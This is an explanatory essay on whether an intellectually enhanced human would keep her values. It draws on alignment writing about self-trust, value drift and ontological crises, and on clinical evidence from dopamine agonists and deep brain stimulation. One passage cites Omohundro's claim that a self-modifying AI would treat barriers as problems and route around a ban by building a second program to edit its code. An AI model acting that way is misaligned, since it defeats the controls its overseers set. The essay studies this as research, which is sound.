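The obstacle applies to agents that insist on proof, and people trust surgeons and pilots without it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of proving them, and showed that it roughly comes to trust its own later judgement. Their method is far too slow to use, and it concerns what the reasoner believes, while Maria's friends worry about what she will want. One contributor to the discussion under *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* was about 95 percent confident that a sound mathematics of Vingean reflection exists, but gave perhaps a 10 percent chance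 that anyone would find it before superhuman minds arrive. Until someone does, Maria would have to rely on ordinary evidence, and even a flawless logician who could read all her own rules could not certify an equally flawless successor by inspecting them.

### One small pill at a time

Gandhi's decision was easy because the pill would change him completely. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander offers him a million dollars to take a weaker pill, which makes him only 1 percent less reluctant to murder. A Gandhi with 99 percent of his pacifism is still very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. He decides he can safely go down to 95 percent and no further, and takes five pills.

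But the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 percent of the original Gandhi's pacifism. He doesn't want to be a murderer either, but he wouldn't greatly mind being at 90 percent, so he takes five more. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5 points more murderous, after twenty rounds he will have a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to murder. Each version has applied the inequality with a slightly different U.

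A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense would avoid this, because it would foresee that the 95 percent Gandhi will keep taking pills and would count the eventual murders against the first pill. It might then refuse even the first pill, which seems a waste, since one pill on its own would do a lot of good. Alexander suggests that Gandhi instead commit to a limit in advance, by swearing to stop at five or by giving a friend his most valuable possessions to destroy if he takes a sixth. The limit is arbitrary, but it works if he treats crossing it as giving up on limits altogether. Alexander limits his computer games the same way. At midnight he always wants ten more minutes, and at ten past he wants ten more, so he does better to decide early in the evening to stop at midnight.

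Maria would find it harder to build such a fence. Gandhi knows that each pill weakens his values by 1 percent. Maria can count her upgrades, but she can't measure what each one does to her values. Gandhi also stays about as clever as he was, so his friend can hold him to the bargain. Omohundro warns that an intelligent agent that wants to modify itself will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. He thinks that if engineers made the idea of editing its code nauseating, it might build a second program to do the editing. If the upgraded Maria no longer wanted the fence, it would hold only if the Maria of forty had designed it to restrain somebody much cleverer than herself.

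Two illustrations with invented figures show how quickly small dangers can add up.

Suppose Maria is offered fifty upgrades, each with an independent 2 percent chance of causing a harmful shift that nobody notices. The chance that all fifty go well is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. Yet on the payoffs above, she would be right to accept a 2 percent risk, and she might accept it fifty times. To have a 90 percent chance of getting through all fifty safely, she would need to cut the risk of each to about 0.2 percent. These figures depend heavily on the risks being independent. If the danger came from one peculiarity of her brain that would spoil either every upgrade or none, the chance that all went well would stay at 98 percent.

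Suppose instead that each of a hundred upgrades moves her values by one unit. If the directions are random, the shifts partly cancel, and her values typically end up about √100 = 10 units from where they began. If the shifts all point the same way, her values end up 100 units away.

Gandhi's pills all changed him in the same direction. Maria's upgrades might do the same to her if her engineers used one method each time and it always strengthened deliberation and weakened feeling. Her own choices could also have this effect, because a Maria who had grown slightly less interested in company would be slightly more willing to accept an upgrade that reduced her interest further. But if she noticed the trend and disliked it, she could pick upgrades that changed her in the opposite direction, and might end up less than 10 units from where she started. Whether she would notice depends on how well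 she can introspect.

### Would better self-knowledge keep her values steady?

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that people's values become more stable as they get better at introspection. Few people now seriously try to steer their values, and hardly any of those who do know much neuroscience or evolutionary psychology. An enhanced person would have a better theory of her motives, perceive them more finely and have better tools for adjusting them. If each upgrade improved her thinking and introspection together, her values would then become more stable each time.

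The post's example is depression. Depressed people often want to enjoy the things they used to enjoy, but can't. In Arbital's terms, they want to preserve their values but lack the skill. The author suspects that most depression comes from the brain's reduced ability to rewire itself, and that someone who could adjust that ability directly would recover. If so, self-modification would sometimes restore values that an unmodified brain had lost.

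The author also expects most of the ways a self-modified mind could get stuck, such as narcissism or an inability to change one's mind, to make it less capable and so less dangerous. But some would not, such as caring less about outsiders, which comes naturally to most people and doesn't stop anyone from being brilliant. The author hopes that a person who understood the evolutionary origins of this tendency could correct for it, but has no way to deal with traps that nobody predicts. The post also doesn't settle how an implant could greatly improve thinking while leaving it open to introspection. One suggestion is for the implant to translate its activity back into ordinary brain signals every few steps, so that the person could still sense what it was doing.

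Self-knowledge may plausibly grow with intelligence, but the evidence is not encouraging. People who missed the swapped photographs and reversed moral opinions often defended them fluently, and a cleverer person might simply be more fluent. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think themselves less prone to biases than others are. Participants who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability had a blind spot that was no smaller and, if anything, slightly larger. The study tested people within the normal range of ability and looked at errors of reasoning, not values. It therefore can't rule out that far greater intelligence would help, but it suggests that greater intelligence wouldn't automatically bring self-knowledge.

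Seeing one's values clearly also doesn't guarantee keeping them. Ruth, who lost her compassion after a head injury, might describe her indifference accurately and not mind it. Introspection would protect Maria only if she used it before an upgrade, while she still cared, to predict what the upgrade would do. To make that prediction, she would need to know how a brain she doesn't yet have would feel from the inside.

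People who feel that they kept what mattered as they grew up may also be judging in hindsight, and calling whatever survived their true values. Before reliable contraception, most people's wishes for sex and for children were tied together. Technology separated them, and many people now regard the result as what everyone had really wanted, though a survey taken beforehand might have found considerable disagreement. A defender of human stability can reply that hardly anybody would take a pill that left them caring about almost nothing they care about now, if they understood exactly what it did. That is probably true, but Maria's pills don't come with an explanation of how they would change her values.

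Another contributor to the discussion of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* doubts that any formula for safe self-improvement exists. A mind would have to keep thinking about how to improve itself safely, replace small parts one at a time, and stay honest with whoever was checking it. This contributor would put more trust in a record of keeping promises that required sacrifice than in kindness, because a kind mind might come to care more about new beings it could create than about the people already alive. The contributor's nearest human example is a couple who stay in love through decades of change. The contributor admits the example is imperfect, because couples grow together, while an enhanced mind would have to stay committed to people who could no longer be its intellectual partners.

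## How could greater intelligence change motives unintentionally?

Maria can refuse an upgrade that she knows would make her colder, so she is in more danger from upgrades that nobody expects to affect her motives. An upgrade meant only to make her smarter might upset the balance between parts of her brain, or give her a new understanding of the world that no longer includes the things she cares about. It might also lead her to discard some of her values while trying to make them consistent, or leave her brilliant but with no desire to do anything.

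### Upsetting the balance

Yudkowsky's "Growing Up is Hard" (2009) is mostly about the balance between parts of the brain. He argues that each part evolved to work alongside the others as they are. An engineer might notice that humans have more frontal cortex than chimpanzees and decide to give Maria even more. But the frontal cortex competes with other regions to direct attention. If it grew, its signals would win more often, and she would notice different things. Over the years she would learn to want different things, even though the engineer hadn't touched the circuits that produce her motives.

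Yudkowsky's example is Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of a small piece of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome are usually talkative and very friendly, and as children they show little of the normal fear of strangers, but many never learn basic arithmetic. Yudkowsky follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who wrote in *The Symbolic Species* (1997) that the back of the cortex is unusually small in these people while the frontal lobes are about normal in size. Signals from the frontal lobes, including those that draw attention to other people, may therefore meet less competition.

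The evidence for this explanation is mixed. According to the Salk Institute's *Williams syndrome, the brain, and music*, the whole brain is about 15 percent smaller than usual in people with the syndrome, but the temporal lobe, which helps with language and music, is also about normal in size, so normal size is not unique to the frontal lobes. Bownds (2007) describes another possible cause in *Williams Syndrome*. A pathway from the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, to the amygdala usually signals that a face is angry or dangerous, and in people with the syndrome it is inactive. They may approach strangers because they get no warning, rather than because friendliness overpowers everything else.

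A later experiment on mice is closer to Maria's case. In 2019 Boaz Barak, Guoping Feng and colleagues deleted one of the genes that people with Williams syndrome lack, but only in certain forebrain neurons. The mice became unusually sociable. Their nerve fibres had thinner insulation and carried signals less well. A drug that improved conduction returned their social behaviour to normal. Maria's implants would also change how signals travel between regions of her brain. But neither the syndrome nor the mutation makes anyone cleverer overall, so these cases show only that a change in signalling can alter a social motive.

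If the danger grows with each upgrade, as Yudkowsky expects, early successes would make later upgrades look safer than they are. Suppose the first upgrade has a 0.1 percent chance of doing harm, the second 0.2 percent, and so on up to 5 percent for the fiftieth. Maria would have about a 72 percent chance of getting through the first twenty-five safely, but only about a 38 percent chance for the next twenty-five.

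### Why didn't evolution do it already?

Evolution gives another reason to expect hidden drawbacks from enhancement. If a simple mutation could make people much cleverer without harming them, it would probably have spread long ago. In *Algernon's Law*, which he wrote as a teenager, Yudkowsky (1996) stated the rule that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The disadvantage could involve a change in motives, though it need not.

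Yudkowsky's own plan for getting round the rule shows one way this might happen. He guessed that particular emotions evolved to call up particular abilities. Frustration, for example, would call up the ability to devise new combinations, and despair the ability to work out why something keeps failing. A surgeon could stimulate one emotion continuously from childhood, and the matching ability would take over neurons from neighbouring abilities. Under this plan, Maria might become a superb diagnostician by being kept in permanent despair. Yudkowsky called the pairings tentative and admitted that there was basically no way to predict the side effects.

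Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, ask of any proposed enhancement why we have not already evolved to be that way. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, evolution may have been unable to produce the trait, or evolution may have favoured something other than what we value. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, so a brain that used even more would have been a serious handicap when food was scarce. Now it might need only a few extra meals, and in that case we would have no special reason to expect a change in motives.

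Evolution is also slow. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) describe a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent and would take 9,200 generations, or more than 200,000 years, to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population. Many useful mutations may still be rare for this reason, so giving them to more people need not have a hidden drawback.

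Another possible reason we lack an enhancement is that evolution favoured something else, and this explanation is less reassuring about motives. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Our ancestors might have had fewer children if they had taken it, because they would have spared enemies who later came back, or helped people who never returned the favour. We might welcome those effects. But if the same explanation applies to memory, then a much better memory probably changes behaviour in some way that once led people to have fewer children. Bostrom and his co-authors advise caution when nobody can guess what that change is.

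An enhancement can pass their test and still affect motives. They suggest that concentrating on a page for a long time is now more useful than watching for predators, so a drug that shifted attention from the surroundings to the page might be worth taking. It would probably help Maria with her paperwork. But a doctor who never looks up from a patient's notes is less likely to notice that the patient's husband is frightened, and so less likely to pity him.

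### What happened to the cleverer mice

Geneticists have produced many animals that seem to break Algernon's law. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) lists more than forty kinds of mouse in which a genetic change improved memory. The best known have extra copies of a receptor component that lets neurons respond for longer when two signals arrive together. They learn mazes faster, and they learn and unlearn fears faster. Bostrom and colleagues add that these mice are more sensitive to pain. Laboratory mice have plenty of food and no predators, so such changes might still be harmful in the wild.

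McGirr, Lipina and colleagues (2015), in *Specific Inhibition of Phosphodiesterase-4B Results in Anxiolysis and Facilitates Memory Acquisition*, studied mice with a mutation that made one enzyme about a quarter less active. The mutants found a hidden platform in a pool of water sooner than normal mice, and were better at recognising a young mouse they had met the day before. They were also much less afraid. When the researchers put food in one arm of a maze and bobcat urine in another, normal mice avoided the urine, but the mutants explored both arms equally, even though their sense of smell was normal.

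The loss of fear may even explain part of the improvement. Normal mice that explored a bright, exposed arena for ten minutes didn't seem to remember where the objects had been, while the mutants remembered after exploring for five. *Phosphodiesterase 4B*, a review of research on the enzyme, notes that making surroundings less frightening helps animals learn because it changes what motivates them to explore. So a test might show that Maria's memory had improved even though the upgrade had mainly made her less anxious. Her engineers would count this as a success, and they might not ask whether some of her care for her patients had come from fear of harming them.

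However, memory and fear don't always change together. *Neurobiology of Memory and Anxiety* lists mice that learn better and are less anxious. It also lists a mutation that improved one kind of learning without changing anxiety, and another that improved learning about danger and raised anxiety. The side effects depend on which gene researchers alter, so testing could help engineers choose better targets.

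### Could engineers keep everything in proportion?

Some readers of "Growing Up is Hard" thought Yudkowsky had underestimated how much disturbance a brain can tolerate. People often recover abilities after brain damage because other regions take over, and surgeons can transplant a kidney although evolution never prepared the body for it. If Maria's doctors made small changes and waited years between them, her brain would probably adapt to many of them. That is a good reason to expect her abilities to survive, but her motives could still change as her brain adapted. An antidepressant greatly improved one reader's mood and energy but also made him quick to start pointless arguments, and he doubted that a less introspective person would have noticed the change.

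The economist Robin Hanson replied that engineers could avoid the problem by enhancing every part of the brain equally. Speeding up the whole brain by the same amount should obviously leave it working, and adding neurons in the same proportion everywhere probably would too. Evolution could not make neurons much faster or supply energy for many more of them, so the fact that it didn't make these changes is no reason to suspect a hidden drawback.

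An emulation could be sped up uniformly, which would keep the parts of Maria's brain in step with one another but put her out of step with other people. If she ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, a ten-second pause in a conversation would feel to her like almost three hours. The neurons that make mice look for company start firing soon after a mouse is left alone, and nobody knows what similar neurons would do in somebody who waited that long for every reply. Her engineers could slow her down for conversations, or they could give her other fast minds to talk to, though she might then grow closer to those minds than to her old friends.

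Adding neurons is harder because not everything can grow in proportion. If Maria had twice as many neurons and each kept the same number of connections, any two neurons would be half as likely to be connected. To prevent that, each neuron would need twice as many connections, and her brain would have four times as many in total. The engineers would have to decide whether to preserve the number of connections per neuron or the likelihood that two neurons are connected, and the right choice might differ between the cortex and the small circuits that produce hunger or pity.

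### Losing the concepts that values depend on

An upgrade that left every circuit in balance could still change how Maria sees the world. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its model of the world no longer contains the concepts it uses to express its values. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that must keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it represents as the movement of atoms. If its physics is replaced with quantum mechanics, the new theory may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom. The machine then can't tell whether it is achieving its goal.

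De Blanc's solution is to translate the new picture into the old one. For each state *s* in the new picture, the agent works out how likely it is to correspond to each state *t* in the old one. It then gives *s* the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

U(new)(s) = sum over t of P(t given s) × U(old)(t)

To find the probabilities, a program looks for translations in both directions that make the two pictures' predictions match as closely as possible. It compares what each picture predicts will happen after each action and what the agent will see, then adjusts the translations little by little until it can't reduce the differences any further.

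He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five squares. The table below shows the program's best translation, rounded slightly. The last row is an added example in which the agent wanted to stand on the second of the four squares.

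| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square it matches | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the agent wanted the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if it wanted old square 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand end keeps its value, as most people would expect. But an agent that had wanted the second square would now give half value to the middle one, which it had never had an opinion about. Another method of translation might give a different answer, and the agent's original goal wouldn't determine which was right. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for a large model of the world. Even for this corridor, the program found several solutions, and he used the best of ten runs.

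People may face the same problem. Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, describes a robot that collects loose change around the house until a prankster upgrades its picture of the world to modern particle physics. The robot crashes because its goals refer to coins and the new picture contains only particles. Dai thinks human values similarly refer to oneself, other people and lifeless matter, as if these were basic parts of the world. We think of pain as something that belongs to a person, and would not know how to find it in a list of particles. We avoid the robot's failure by keeping our ordinary picture and using physics only for particular problems.

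Sources disagree about whether a change in religious belief is serious enough to count as an ontological crisis. LessWrong's glossary entry *Ontological Crisis* treats losing faith in God as a clear example, because goals that made sense before may no longer do so. Dai thinks it isn't one, because a former believer still sees a world of people and things, with only God removed. If Dai is right, Daniel's conversion was also a mild change, because he only added God to the world he already believed in.

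Most people's motives seem to survive such discoveries. Physics students go on loving their parents, and one of Dai's readers said that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them harder to eat. Another was depressed for about two weeks after he stopped believing that the universe has a meaning, but then found that he still cared about things. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that writers on AI usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious what humans would want.

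A more theoretical reply is that Maria's brain already turns the physical world into a picture of people and things, and then turns that picture into feelings about them. Together, the two steps assign a value to the physical world, so her values already apply to it even though she has never thought about particles. This is a good answer for a physics student, whose brain keeps producing the same picture. But if an upgrade changed how Maria's brain produces the picture, the second step might have nothing familiar to turn into feelings. She would be safer if her engineers added new concepts and left the old ones in place.

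Some discoveries may change people's values even without enhancement. In 2014 Azim Shariff and colleagues reported that students who took a neuroscience course became less keen on punishing criminals for retribution. They suggested that people find it harder to think a criminal deserves to suffer once they see behaviour as the product of a brain. A 2022 review of experiments that weakened people's belief in free will found little effect on their other attitudes, so the 2014 result may not be reliable.

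Brain emulation would raise harder questions. Dai doubts that our ordinary picture would still work if people had vast numbers of copies of themselves. One reader described someone who wants everyone's views to count equally. If Maria makes a thousand copies of herself, they might have one vote between them or a thousand. "Growing Up is Hard" says a person is "murdered" when somebody replaces them with an earlier backup. A reader answered that if this happened soon after the backup, it would be more like forgetting a day. The two writers may have had much the same ideas about murder before they considered this case. Maria could keep all her concern for patients and still come to see deleting a patient as a minor inconvenience.

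### Tidying up her values

A cleverer Maria would probably also think more about her own motives. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* argues that an AI that did this might remove its own curiosity. Curiosity is a rough guide to which questions are worth investigating. A sufficiently clever mind could calculate this directly:

value of an answer = expected result with the answer − expected result without it

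Suppose a patient has a strange rash that will clear up in a week whatever anyone does. Finding the cause has no practical use unless it might help somebody else, but a curious doctor looks it up anyway. An AI that wasn't fond of its own curiosity might see this as wasted effort and replace the impulse with a calculation of whether the answer would be useful.

Kindness could disappear in a similar way. Perhaps it evolved partly because people who helped others received help in return. If Maria came to see kindness as a crude method of keeping allies, and could work out exactly whom she would benefit from helping, she might decide that she no longer needed it. Each impulse she removed would also stop influencing what she removed next. If she gave up her loyalty to particular people because it was unfair to strangers, she would have one less reason to keep the pity she feels most strongly for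 whoever is in front of her.

The argument is weaker for humans than for the AI. Most people who learn why sweet things taste good go on enjoying them, and parents don't love their children less after reading about evolution. People judge their impulses partly by how they feel about them, and they are fond of many that they can't justify. They also acquire new ones. For example, someone who has driven the same way to the shops a hundred times may miss the route after moving house, although they only took it to get groceries. Hardly anyone thinks such an attachment needs a justification, although a mind that required a reason for everything would have trouble giving one.

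Still, some evidence suggests that thinking carefully about kindness can reduce it. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave more to one named, hungry girl than to a cause described with statistics. People who had learned about this inconsistency gave about half as much to the girl and hardly any more to the cause, so they became more consistent by becoming less generous. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study with about a thousand people in 2023, they did not find the original difference between donations to the girl and to the cause.

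A person can also remove inconsistencies by following one value too far. One of Dai's readers had come across two people whose compassion for suffering animals made them want to exterminate nearly all animals, apart from a few pampered pets. People who reach such conclusions usually have other feelings that stop them from acting, and they can't delete those feelings.

At forty, Maria could decide that pity was a bias and still find herself sitting beside a crying patient. After enough upgrades, she might be able to remove the pity. Her fondness for it would give her a reason not to, but that fondness depends on her brain too. If an earlier upgrade had strengthened deliberation and weakened feeling, she would be more like the AI in the argument by the time she decided whether to remove her pity.

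### Losing the drive to act

Maria might also keep all her values but not act on them. In MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), the neuroscientist Ed Boyden argues that people who hope for ever-greater intelligence have paid too little attention to motivation. Achieving anything difficult takes persistence, and sometimes means refusing to see how bad the odds are. A very intelligent being might see the odds too clearly to persist. It might work out how long the sun has left, conclude that nothing it builds will last, and play video games instead.

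The reasoning is weak, and a more intelligent being should be better at noticing that. A patient's pain matters now whether or not anybody remembers it in a billion years. Thomas Nagel's *The Absurd* (1971) points out that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning it doesn't matter now that it won't. But people who lose their drive often haven't been persuaded by an argument. If an upgrade weakened the systems that make Maria want things, she could see what was wrong with the argument and still not feel motivated to get out of bed.

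Boyden also worries that, even without despair, a cleverer mind might lose its way. It can imagine many more courses of action, so it may struggle to choose between them or may forget what it was trying to do. It can also invent more absorbing distractions. He fears that a whole society might end up at what mathematicians call a fixed point, a state that a process leaves unchanged and often draws nearby states towards. Suppose that after each upgrade Maria works half as many hours a day as before, plus one. Starting from ten hours, she would work six, then four, then three, then two and a half. Further upgrades would bring her ever closer to the fixed point of two hours. Boyden imagines people watching videos for ever, which might be peaceful but extremely dull.

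He gives no evidence that greater intelligence has this effect, and it could do the opposite. A cleverer person might be better at choosing, and at avoiding what she knew would waste her time. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky hoped to remove the boredom and fatigue that stop people working on one thing for years. That would solve Boyden's problem, but boredom and fatigue also make people stop for dinner and talk to their families. If Maria no longer felt bored or tired, she might neglect everything except her current project.

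Direct stimulation of the brain would be the most powerful distraction. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrodes were in certain places, the rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve her pain. It also produced erotic sensations, and at times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Sometimes she begged her family to keep the device from her, but she soon demanded it back.

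The equation for learning from reward suggests why this can be so hard to resist. Normally the error shrinks as the brain learns to expect a reward, so the value of a light that predicts juice stops rising at about 1. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that some drugs cause a burst of dopamine that never shrinks:

δ = the larger of D and (r + γV(next) − V(now) + D)

Here D is the extra dopamine the drug produces. If D is 1 and the brain adds a tenth of δ each time, the value of taking the drug rises by at least 0.1 with every dose. After a hundred doses it is at least 10, which is ten times the value of the juice, and still rising. An electrode that stimulated dopamine neurons might have the same effect. The model is too simple, because learned values can't rise forever in a real brain, and a later experiment with rats and cocaine contradicted one of its predictions. But it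 shows how someone could come to want a thing more and more without enjoying it more or thinking it any better.

If Maria still cared about her patients, she would have good reason to refuse such a device, for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill. She could also give somebody else the controls. But she might accept an implant for another purpose and discover the effect by accident, as Portenoy's patient did. Greater intelligence might not help by then, because it would make her better at getting the controls back.

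### Would better engineering prevent this?

Upsetting the brain's balance is mostly an engineering failure. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently capable AI might upgrade one part of a brain while adjusting everything that depended on it, and engineers who could do the same would avoid most of the damage. There might be exceptions, because if an animal learns better because it is less afraid, nobody can give it that improvement without reducing its fear.

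A loss of drive could result from damage to the brain or occur without any malfunction. Apathy might come from a damaged circuit, which better engineering could avoid. But an electrode that makes someone want more stimulation may be working perfectly, and distractions would become more absorbing as the people who invented them became more intelligent.

Maria would acquire new concepts and tidier values without any mistake, because she would understand the world and herself better, which was the purpose of the upgrades. Her engineers could find every circuit she had at forty working exactly as before, even though she had calmly decided that her patients mattered less than she used to think.

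## What happens to motives when real brains are altered or unusually able?

No one has yet undergone radical enhancement, so the evidence about Maria must come from people who resemble her in only one respect. Drugs, electrodes, injuries and diseases have altered the motivation systems of many patients, but hardly any of them became cleverer. Gifted people are much cleverer than average, though not because anyone altered their brains.

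### Compulsions on a Parkinson's drug

Parkinson's disease gradually kills neurons that produce dopamine, which leaves patients stiff, slow and shaky. Many take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and many also take a dopamine agonist, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors directly. Doctors prescribe both to help patients move, but some patients on agonists have begun to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

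*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010) looked for these problems in 3,090 patients, chosen at random from people with clinic appointments in the United States and Canada. The interviewers did not know which drugs each patient took. When the team first presented the results, MDedge reported that 17 percent of patients on agonists had at least one of four disorders, compared with 7 percent of the others.

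| Disorder | Patients on a dopamine agonist | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

To find out whether the drugs came before the compulsions, which a one-time survey can't show, a French team led by Jean-Christophe Corvol followed 411 recently diagnosed patients for about three years on average. According to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018), 306 of them had no impulse control disorder at the start, and 94 of those developed one. The estimated risk over five years was 52 percent for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12 percent for those who never had. That gap may somewhat overstate the drugs' effect, because doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients,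 who are more prone to these disorders anyway. The risk also rose with the dose and the length of treatment. Thirty patients with a disorder stopped taking agonists, and half of them were free of it a year later.

The disease itself could also be partly responsible, since it damages the dopamine system before patients take any drug. But *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* reports on 103 patients who had not yet started treatment. Screening flagged 17.5 percent of them as possible cases, about the same share as among healthy people, and none met the full criteria for a disorder.

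Doctors also often use agonists to treat another illness, tumours of the pituitary gland. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders in patients* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of people with these tumours. It found that the odds of a compulsive disorder were 2.39 times as high in patients on the drugs as in people not taking them. If 10 percent of untreated people had such a disorder, about 21 percent of treated people would. The increase was clear for compulsive sexual behaviour, but the increase for gambling could have been due to chance. All the studies were observational and relied on patients' own reports.

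Each of these studies has weaknesses, but together they make it very likely that the drugs cause the compulsions. Doctors prescribed the drugs to treat movement problems or a tumour, but the drugs also changed what some patients wanted. In *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders and compulsive behaviours*, a Spanish study of 613 people with Parkinson's disease, the patients with compulsions were more likely to have had an impulsive personality, or earlier compulsions, before they became ill. So Maria's engineers could test an implant on a hundred volunteers and might still not know what it would do to her.

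It is less clear whether these patients' values changed. A man who bets his savings while wishing he could stop has acquired a craving, but he may care about the same things as before. The neurologist Laura Boylan, who wrote an editorial on the French study, warned that some patients are too ashamed to tell their doctors, while others don't consider their behaviour a problem. The patients who see no problem are a more worrying guide to what might happen to Maria, because they don't resist the change.

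### A new taste for Johnny Cash

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device in the chest. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man, referred to as Mr B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006, when he was 59, surgeons put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Within six months his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and started calling himself "Mr. B. II".

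Mr B. had never cared much about music, and for decades he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and songs in Dutch. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else without getting tired of it. He would walk up and down the room feeling like the hero of a film. But whenever the batteries ran down, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

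An ordinary change of taste, such as coming to love a song after hearing it at a good moment, should survive a flat battery, so the stimulation was probably sustaining this one. Mantione and colleagues considered whether Cash had become a new obsession, but thought not, because Mr B. listened for pleasure rather than to relieve anxiety and didn't mind being kept from listening. They suggest that he may have liked music that suited his new confidence. If so, the stimulation changed his taste by changing his mood and self-image. This would also explain why he went back to the Rolling Stones when the batteries ran down, if his confidence faded then too.

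Mantione and colleagues do not report switching the device off without the patient's knowledge, which would have been a better test. He is only one patient, and doctors write up cases like his because they are strange. Still, his case shows that a new and quite specific liking can appear after an operation for something else, and that the person may be delighted with it.

Stories like this have helped to persuade many ethicists that brain stimulation changes who people are. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles to examine the evidence for this belief. They found a growing number of theoretical papers about changes in personality, identity and autonomy, but very few studies that had gathered evidence of such changes. This matters because patients who fear such changes might refuse an operation that would help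 them.

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that the trials Gilbert's team wanted might not settle whether stimulation changes people directly. Suppose doctors switch on the devices of half their patients, chosen at random. The patients whose tremor stops can go out, work and see friends again, and their personalities may change because their lives have. An average can also hide changes in individual patients. If stimulation made ten patients warmer and ten others colder by the same amount, the average change would be zero.

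Evidence of the kind Gilbert's team asked for is still thin. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the general weaknesses of the research. It is also hard to say what counts as a change of personality in someone with a psychiatric illness. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study based on interviews with 18 people who had stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, discusses this problem at length. Mr B. had been ill since he was a boy, so nobody knew what he would have been like without the disorder. The confident man who loved Johnny Cash might have been closer to that than the anxious one.

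### Who notices the change?

Maria's friends plan to rely on what she tells them and what they see. Studies of patients have compared these two sources. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* reports that people with Parkinson's disease and their carers rated the patients' personalities similarly before the patients had electrodes implanted. Afterwards, the carers' and clinicians' ratings became significantly worse, while the patients' self-ratings hardly changed. For apathy, the families' figure was 4.86 and the patients' was 1.3, and the gap for loss of inhibition was almost the same.

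That would suggest trusting the friends over Maria, but other studies don't support such a simple rule. In *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026) gave the same questionnaire to 42 patients on agonists and to someone close to each of them. Twenty patients reported more trouble than their carers did, 17 reported less, and five pairs gave the same total. The average difference was close to zero, but some pairs disagreed widely. Five patients scored high enough to count as having a disorder, and the carers' answers agreed in only two of those cases. Staubo and colleagues tentatively suggest that people with the worst problems may hide them. In an earlier Swiss study of 64 pairs, by contrast, carers reported more compulsive sexual behaviour than patients did.

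Patients may not notice that they have become apathetic, and their families may not know about the gambling. Even their doctors took several years after the newer agonists came into use to recognise what the drugs were doing. Maria's friends would do well to ask both her and each other, but if her upgrades came every few months, they might not find out about a change until several upgrades later.

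Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied which changes make a person seem like somebody else. They surveyed 248 relatives, mostly spouses, of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and self-control early on. Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory, at least at first, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly damages movement. The relatives rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and on 15 others, including intelligence, curiosity and humour. They also said whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger, and how much the patient was still the same person underneath.

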